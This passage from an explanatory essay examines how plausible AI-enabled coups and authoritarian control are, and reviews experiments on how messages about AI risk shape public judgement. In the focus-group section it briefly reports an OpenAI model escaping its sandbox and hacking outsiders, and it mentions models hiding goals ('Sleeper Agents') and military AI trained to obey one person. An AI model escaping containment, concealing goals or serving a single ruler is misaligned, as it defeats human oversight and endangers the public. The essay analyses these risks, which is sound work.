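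The record is therefore more reassuring in some countries than in others. Norwegians have good grounds for confidence, based on EIU's results. Hungarians might have felt just as safe in 2010, when V-Dem rated their country a liberal democracy, but V-Dem has rated it an autocracy since 2018.

### Can anyone test the scenarios?

If no AI-enabled coup has happened by 2046, people who warned of one can say it will come later. A sceptic could fairly complain that such a prediction can never be proved wrong. People make the same complaint about predictions of human extinction, so it helps to know what the two sides in that argument disagree about.

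Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI language models to reconstruct the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast. They sorted the premises of each argument into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and found that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The two sides seldom disagreed about current facts and differed mostly over forecasts and causes.

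Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and the models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions in the interviews. Still, the result suggests that the disagreement is easier to resolve than a clash of values would be, because evidence can eventually bear on forecasts and causes.

Koçak and colleagues examined extinction, jobs and relationships, but not authoritarian control. Some of the arguments they reconstructed also apply to it, though at least one then supports the opposite side. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. If he is right, a small group could not count on the exclusive access that Forethought considers a major risk factor for a coup. But this is no reason for people in Xinjiang to worry less, because technology that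 spreads quickly also reaches the police there.

LeCun also expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. That could protect people from propaganda in countries where they can choose their own assistant. But a government could ban or alter the assistants, and no assistant can prevent an arrest. More broadly, he hopes developers will improve AI gradually and deal with problems as they appear. This reasoning applies poorly to authoritarian control because it relies on developers wanting to fix a system that threatens everyone, and a ruler who benefits from surveillance would not see it as a problem.

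Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist about AI, compares permanent control of a superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He means this as a warning, but a dictator who wants AI to enforce his wishes after his death would need the same kind of control. Anyone who accepts Yampolskiy's argument therefore has a reason to doubt stable totalitarianism.

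Predictions of authoritarian control are easier to test than predictions of extinction, because authoritarian control leaves survivors who can study it and there are many countries to compare. Beraja and colleagues have already tested one step, the effect of police AI on protest. "Sleeper Agents" tested another, whether a model can hide its goals. Anyone can also check whether armies are giving AI systems control of weapons, and whose orders those systems follow. A person who predicts a coup could say in advance which of these steps must come first, and by when.

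No track record can prove that a regime is permanent. Even if one lasted for 200 years, it might not last for another 200. A sceptic can reasonably decline to put much confidence in any estimate of the risk of permanent authoritarian control, including an estimate of zero.

### Could AI help the other side?

Technology has often helped people to organise against governments. Beraja and colleagues cite research showing that social media and other communications technology supported protest movements in many settings. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect something similar with AI. They think governments usually have the advantage at first, because advanced surveillance is expensive and needs central coordination, but that citizens then learn how the systems work and gain digital tools of their own.

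Courts can also rule against such surveillance. In 2023, Glukhin won his case at the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy. Russia no longer recognised the court by then, but the ruling set a precedent for countries that do.

These examples show that people can resist surveillance, but they don't show that AI helps them do it. The lawyers in Glukhin's case relied on human rights law, and protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against the cameras. Anastasopoulos and Lian recommend research on AI tools for democratic movements, along with encryption and ways around censorship, but they don't measure what such tools have achieved.

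There is more evidence against disbelief. Beraja and colleagues found that firms that won their first police contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in one country can therefore pay for better tools that other governments then buy. Anastasopoulos and Lian are skeptical about authoritarian AI, but they concede that governments have far greater resources than dissidents. Activists who use the best American models must send their data to a company's servers and may lose access if its terms change. They can run open models themselves, but many of these come from firms in authoritarian countries, and hidden restrictions are hard to detect.

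Even if citizens and rulers had equal access to AI, they wouldn't have equal power. A journalist could use AI to search thousands of leaked contracts for evidence of corruption, but she would also need somewhere to publish it and a prosecutor willing to act, whereas a police force needs only permission to use its cameras. AI may therefore help citizens most where courts and newspapers are already strong, and help rulers most where those institutions are weak. That would justify some optimism in healthy democracies but very little in autocracies.

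### How far doubt can go

Doubt about AI-enabled control is hardest to defend for existing autocracies. Police in Xinjiang and Moscow already use AI against people the government distrusts, and Beraja and colleagues have measured an effect on unrest, so it isn't reasonable to dismiss the risk there as science fiction. A sceptic can still reasonably question how large the effect is, and point out that AI didn't prevent mass protest in China or Iran.

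Elected leaders also erode democracies often enough that the idea shouldn't seem far-fetched. There is less support for the claim that AI has much to do with it. Hungary had been an autocracy by V-Dem's measure for seven years when its parliament allowed the police to use facial recognition against people at a Pride march. Media censorship, the most common tactic in the 44 countries that V-Dem counts as declining, is much older than AI. Someone could accept every figure in V-Dem's report and still think that AI will make only a small difference.

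A low estimate of the risk of an AI-enabled coup in a mature democracy is reasonable today. The historical record supports it, and LeCun may be right that nobody will keep a decisive lead. But both reasons depend on conditions that could change. If an army gave AI systems control of its weapons and trained them to obey one person, Ruth should raise her 5% estimate, even if the story still sounded strange to her.

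Disbelief is easiest to defend for permanent worldwide rule. Such a regime would have to defeat or absorb every rival government and then survive its own mistakes indefinitely. Suppose its chance of collapse were only 1% a year. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to stay below 0.07%. People who worry about stable totalitarianism believe that AI could push the risk that low by removing the usual causes of collapse, and nothing in history can rule this out. Yet the AI would have to stay obedient for all that time, and the rulers would have to avoid being misled by their own data. Even 80,000 Hours, which takes the danger seriously, considers it very unlikely.

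## What changes people's judgement, and what can go wrong?

A good explanation of AI-enabled authoritarian control would change the mind of someone who had never heard how it could work, without frightening someone who understands it and still thinks a coup unlikely. Researchers have tested messages about AI on many thousands of people, but most were about extinction, jobs or fake campaign videos. No published experiment appears to have tested a message about authoritarian control on its own and then asked people how likely they thought such control was. The evidence therefore comes from research on related subjects, and some of it applies to authoritarian control better than the rest.

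### Headlines about extinction

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would sound alike.

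The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases are small, about what would result if one reader in four moved up a single point and nobody else changed their answer. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

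Concern about present harms didn't fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the same correction. The larger third experiment found no drop. So the headlines probably don't distract individual readers much. They could still distract institutions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding or to regulators' attention.

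Participants also rated likelihood and impact separately, which is rare in surveys on AI. They thought AI was less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than present harms, but rated the impact of the two about equally. The impact ratings are hard to take literally, since an existential catastrophe would kill everybody. Like the Germans who rated home surveillance as badly as human extinction, participants may have used the scale to express dislike without comparing the outcomes.

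Hoes and Gilardi originally asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm. They added the separate questions because this wording was ambiguous. The increases of 0.28 and 0.25 points both come from the original question, so some readers may have decided that AI *could* wipe out humanity without thinking it any more likely to do so. A survey question about a coup could easily create the same confusion.

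People's estimates can change much more over a whole evening on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But an audience with a starting median of 50% is very different from the general public, and the study had no comparison group of people who didn't attend.

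### Do concrete harms work better?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should stop leading with extinction and talk about jobs and children instead, but its data support much less than it claims.

The data come from 1,063 Americans surveyed over two days in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from a set of 18. The set covered six themes, with three messages each. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about extinction did worst.

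A forced choice like this only ranks the messages against each other, so the extinction messages could have persuaded many people and still lost to the ones about jobs. The survey had no control group, so it can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. Three messages are also a small sample for judging a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, respondents chose mental health messages as best and worst about equally often.

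Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the ranking arises because people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they have not experienced. They concede that they lack direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people judge AI risk. They hope public pressure over jobs and children will produce rules, such as independent audits, that also guard against catastrophe, but accept that it might produce little more than age limits on chatbots.

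None of the 18 messages was about surveillance or authoritarian rule. If the proposed explanation is right, such a message might do better than warnings of extinction did, since dictatorship doesn't make most people think about their own death and surveillance cameras are already familiar. The hoped-for rules would help less against authoritarian control. An audit might find a hidden loyalty in a military AI system, but it wouldn't stop a parliament from allowing facial recognition at a protest.

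### AI deception in election campaigns

Manipulating voters is closer to political control than extinction is. In June 2024, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) divided 1,985 Americans into four groups. One group read examples of campaigns using AI to deceive people, for instance with fake videos or automated accounts posing as ordinary citizens. A second group read about AI in routine campaign work, a third read about AI in contacting voters, and the fourth read nothing.

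Participants then said whether the development and use of powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". Of those who had read about deception, 38% agreed, compared with 29% of those who had read nothing. With 497 people in each group, the margin of error on that nine-point gap is about six points either way, so the true effect could be between three and 15 points.

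Reading about deception also made people feel less in control of their own lives, but it didn't significantly change how fair they thought elections were or what they thought of the political parties. Jungherr and colleagues followed this up with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, some of whom read that one party's candidates had used AI deceptively. Partisans recognised that their own side had broken the rules but didn't think less of their party. Democrats became more supportive of halting AI whichever party was responsible.

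The readers turned against the technology but did not punish the politicians. This is a problem for warnings about authoritarian control, where the danger comes from the people using the AI. A message about a minister who uses AI to track journalists might persuade readers to support banning the software without making the minister any less popular.

Wanting a halt is also an opinion about policy. Someone can support a halt because fake videos disgust her, without changing her estimate of how likely her country is to become a dictatorship.

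### Messages about control itself

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the commercial research firm Engagious, comes closest to testing the message about authoritarian control. It describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script about AI risk. The script's "future problems" included humans using AI to gain control over others, alongside catastrophic misuse and AI acting on its own. The firm gives no separate score for the line about control.

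In the first round, the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the second round, the firm used a real incident. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked outsiders including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped seeing the future problems as implausible fearmongering.

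This is the most direct evidence that a documented case can make an AI risk seem plausible, but it is weak. The firm gives no sample size and had no control group. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. In addition, the incident involved an AI system that escaped human control, whereas a would-be dictator needs AI that stays under his control. A listener could therefore find the Hugging Face story convincing and become less worried about an obedient robot army.

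The experiments on Chinese students' support for social credit and on trust, the latter reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, measured approval of government systems. A student who turned against social credit may already have assumed that the state would abuse it. The Clearer Thinking study varied its description of authoritarian control, but it measured only concern.

### Cases, scenarios and history

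A documented case is the safest way to explain the risk, because readers can check it and don't have to imagine it. But real cases exist only for stronger autocracies and the gradual erosion of democracies. The arrests on the Moscow Metro show that police use cameras against protesters, but not that anyone could seize power with drones. A writer who moves straight from one to the other is using evidence for the first claim to support the second.

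For a coup or permanent rule, the alternative is a scenario that goes through the steps. Scenarios can make a danger feel closer. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about their own life after some event. It asks about their circumstances, writes an opening to match, and suggests the next few words whenever they pause. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, some participants used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a medical appointment because of cuts to science funding. In another, with 894 participants, some used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, other participants either read an expert's story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

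Writing the story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's version did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. This means the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of readers did. Writing also raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations relative to reading. It raised support for science funding by only 0.16, and that support wasn't significantly higher than among people who had written about something unrelated.

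The science-funding comparison isn't quite fair, because the expert's story was about a girl cured of cancer, while the participants wrote about a delay. A bigger worry is that how close a danger feels has little to do with how probable it is. The paper includes a setup for a world in which gravity stops working, and the system could presumably make that feel close too. It would do the same for the scenario about Dr Nathan Reeves and the tanks loyal to him. A scenario explains how something could happen, but vivid detail can also make it seem likelier than it is, so whoever presents one should say which steps are doubtful.

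Historical comparisons may be a good compromise because they are both real and dramatic, but none of these experiments tested one. Trippenbach and colleagues think the 1983 film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, affected opinion because many of its viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, stories about the secret police will work best on people who have lived under one, and Ruth hasn't. Historical comparisons may also backfire, because the Nazi and Soviet regimes ended, and a reader who learns about them may conclude that the next tyranny will end too.

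### Numbers and messengers

A forecast with a number is clearer than a warning that something "could" happen. Ruth can disagree with 25%, ask what it depends on, and later check whether it was any good. But someone could easily repeat the number without its conditions. The LEAP experts' 25% assumed rapid AI progress and covered authoritarian government from any cause, so it would be wrong to call it a one in four chance of an AI dictatorship. No experiment seems to have tested whether such a forecast makes authoritarian control more believable. A change in people's estimates after reading a forecast would also be hard to interpret, because estimates of rare events depend heavily on the answer format.

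Advocates often cite expert opinion. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* informally surveyed Americans to compare several arguments that AI could destroy humanity. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk, and arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control did best. This is mildly encouraging for anyone explaining authoritarian control, which is about people using a new tool. The result is fragile, though. A comment on the AI Impacts blog points out that adding counterarguments reversed the effect, leaving people less worried than when they started.

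The focus groups also suggest that a messenger who persuades one audience can put off another. Conservatives had some reason to discount the chief executives, who were warning about products they were selling. A retired general might be more persuasive to conservatives about the loyalty of robot soldiers, and a civil liberties lawyer might be more persuasive to liberals about cameras. Those are guesses, but a researcher could easily test them by having several speakers deliver the same text.

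### Fear without anything to do

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model of how people respond to frightening messages. In her model, people first judge how severe the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems serious enough, they then judge whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. Their reaction depends on both judgements.

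| What Ruth believes | What the model predicts |
|---|---|
| The danger is trivial or won't affect her | She ignores the message |
| The danger is serious, and she can do something that works | She tries to reduce the danger |
| The danger is serious, and nothing she can do would work | She tries to reduce her fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting the messenger |

The last row matters most here because it means a warning could itself create disbelief. Suppose Ruth reads in an article that her government will soon have a camera on every street, software that infers her opinions, and police robots that obey every order. The article ends there. She decides it's all far-fetched and moves on to other news. A campaigner who hears about her reaction may conclude that the article was too mild and write a more frightening one.

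The evidence for this kind of backfire is weaker than the model's fame suggests. In 2015, Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled the results of more than a hundred papers on fear appeals. They found that frightening messages generally worked, and worked better when they told people what to do. They identified no circumstances in which the messages reliably backfired. However, much of that research was about health, where people can protect themselves by getting vaccinated or quitting smoking. Ruth can't protect herself from an authoritarian government on her own. She can sign a petition for a law requiring police to get a court order before searching footage for a face, but the petition will work only if many others sign.

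The Engagious script did end with proposed measures, such as government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies. In the first round, participants supported these measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and conservatives liked specific measures better than the idea of "more regulation". But one liberal woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Her question would be harder to answer in a message about authoritarian control, because several of the usual remedies for AI risk give the government more power over AI, and that would not reassure someone who has just been given reasons to fear the government.

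Warning people about AI-enabled authoritarian control might reduce their support for regulating AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some systems. If trust causes that support, a warning that damages trust could leave readers more worried about AI but less willing to let anyone regulate it. The survey shows only a correlation, so this effect still needs to be tested.

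Fatalism also does a kind of harm that it doesn't do in health campaigns, because it strengthens the "panopticon bluff" that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. A campaigner who tells Russians that the Moscow Metro's surveillance system detects everything is helping the police, even if she means well. She would do better to report what the system catches and what it misses.

### Losing credibility and taking sides

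Predictions that fail cost the people who made them some trust, and confident predictions cost more. Suppose Ruth hears a specialist give a 60% chance that an AI-enabled coup will topple a major democracy by 2030. She thinks he is equally likely to have real insight or to be guessing. If he has insight, the chance really is 60%, and if he is guessing, she puts it at 5%. When 2030 ends without a coup, the probability that he had insight falls from 50% to

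(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. If he had said 10%, it would have fallen only to 49%. He could have been right both times, because an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten. But Ruth sees only one outcome, and after a few more dramatic forecasts like that one she would stop listening, perhaps just before a warning that mattered.

Party politics could do similar damage. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, say AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. Authoritarian control could polarise people faster than job losses do, because it involves a ruler and readers will want to know who that is. If a campaigner names the current president, his opponents already agree and his supporters will suspect a political attack. If she names nobody, people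 on each side can picture the other side's leader, which makes the message popular but may teach them little about the danger from their own.

One way to limit partisan bias is to use examples from both political sides, or to ask readers to judge a new surveillance power before they learn which party proposed it. In Krishnarajan's experiments, people judged an undemocratic act less harshly when it came with a policy they liked, which suggests why the order matters. Neither method has been tested on AI surveillance, and readers who feel tricked may trust the next message less.

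### When fear favours strong rule

Frightened people sometimes want a stronger government. The political scientist Karen Stenner argues that threats to a society's unity bring out intolerance in people who already prefer conformity and obedience. But Hetherington and Suhay, who studied American attitudes to terrorism in 2011, found that people without authoritarian leanings became more willing to accept limits on civil liberties when they felt threatened, while people with those leanings supported such limits anyway.

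The two accounts disagree about who changes, but either one is a reason for care. Both accounts concern threats such as terrorists and social division, against which a government can pose as the protector. A message that presents the reader's own government as the threat might well have the opposite effect. Messages about a foreign enemy are the risky ones. A reader told that "China will use AI to control us" may reply that America needs more powerful AI, faster and with fewer restraints. The conservatives in the focus groups worried more about China than the liberals did, and some of the men feared that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, although most of those men also supported a binding international agreement.

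*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey on military AI. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated the benefits and risks of AI to society. Two of the four risk statements, on parties manipulating voters and people losing control over their lives, came close to the subject of political control.

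People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues expected. Each extra point on the seven-point risk scale went with 0.10 points more support, also on a seven-point scale, after the analysis controlled for perceived benefits, attitudes to military force and several other factors. The link with perceived benefits was much stronger, at 0.45 points. People who saw more risk in AI were more accepting even of the autonomous weapon, the least popular use in every country.

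Two explanations could account for the link between perceiving AI as risky and supporting military AI. Some respondents may fear AI because it is powerful, assume that rival countries are building military versions, and conclude that their own country needs them too. Or a high risk rating may just mean that the respondent thinks AI is important. Everyone answered all the questions in a single survey, so the results can't separate these explanations or show that perceiving risk causes support for military AI at all. Even if it does, a message that raised perceived risk by half a point would raise support by only about 0.05 points.

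The direction still matters, because a coup would depend on some of the uses people were rating. If a warning led an army to buy robots sooner, Forethought's scenario of robots loyal to a president would become more likely, so a message test ought to include a question about military AI.

### A message test, step by step

To test whether a short text about facial recognition at protests changes what people expect, a researcher could write two versions. The first would describe the Moscow and Budapest cases, including what the cameras failed to stop. The second would add a workable response, such as the court-order law. A control group would read a text of the same length about a neutral use of AI, such as translating menus. Hoes and Gilardi's control group read nothing, so any difference between it and the group that read about extinction could partly reflect the effect of reading about AI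 at all.

Each participant then answers four separate questions. She estimates how likely it is, from 0% to 100%, that police in her country will use facial recognition against peaceful protesters within ten years. Next, she assumes that this has happened and says how bad it would be. She also says how worried she is and which policies she supports. A random half of participants give the likelihood as "1 in ..." instead of a percentage, which shows whether the message or the answer format changed the estimates.

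She also needs enough people. Suppose 29% of those who read about menus put the chance at 50% or more, and she wants to detect a rise to 38%, the same shift that Jungherr and colleagues found for halting AI. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real, the number needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.29 × 0.71 + 0.38 × 0.62] / (0.38 − 0.29)² ≈ 427

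or about 430. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Smaller effects need far more people. To detect a rise to 33.5%, half as large, she would need about 1,660 in each group.

Four weeks later, she asks the same questions again in a survey that looks unrelated, so that participants don't repeat what they think she wants to hear. Most of the AI message experiments measured answers soon after people had read the text, so they don't show whether a change of opinion lasts long enough to affect an election. If a third of the participants drop out, she has to start with about 645 in each group to finish with 430, or 1,935 people across three groups. She would need many more to find out whether Republicans and Democrats respond differently.

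Anyone who cares about what people do has to measure their behaviour as well as their attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two large experiments in which conversations with AI models persuaded people to sign real petitions and donate money. Across 17,950 responses, there was no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. A text might therefore make a reader expect more surveillance without persuading them to sign a petition, or the reverse.

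### Better judgement or just more worry?

The amount of worry a text produces is a poor measure for the test, because a misleading text could frighten people just as well as an accurate one. Most American voters are also worried about AI already. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 36% of voters called AI "a big threat" and another 35% called it concerning.

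A better aim is calibration, meaning that events a person gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Nobody can check this for a coup, but the researcher can add questions that will be settled within a year or two, such as whether another European country will legalise facial recognition at protests. She can then score each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

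| Ruth's forecasts | For the four events that happen | For the six that don't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading anything | 30% | 30% | 0.25 |
| After an alarming text | 60% | 60% | 0.28 |
| After an informative text | 60% | 20% | 0.09 |

The alarming text doubled all of Ruth's estimates and made them slightly less accurate. The informative text helped her tell the events apart. Both texts might have raised her worry by the same amount, so a survey that measured only worry would have made them look equally successful.

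Good short-term forecasts don't guarantee good judgement about a coup in 20 years, but the researcher can still check whether people's estimates change in line with the evidence. A text about the Moscow Metro should make readers more confident that autocracies use AI against protesters, and should hardly change what they think about permanent worldwide rule. If both estimates rise equally, the text has made readers more alarmed in general. Some estimates should fall, so a campaigner who counted only worried readers would mistake some successes for failures. Ruth's friend put the chance of a coup at 40% after reading a single well-told story, and a text that explained how many things would have to go right for Dr Reeves might lower his estimate to 15%.
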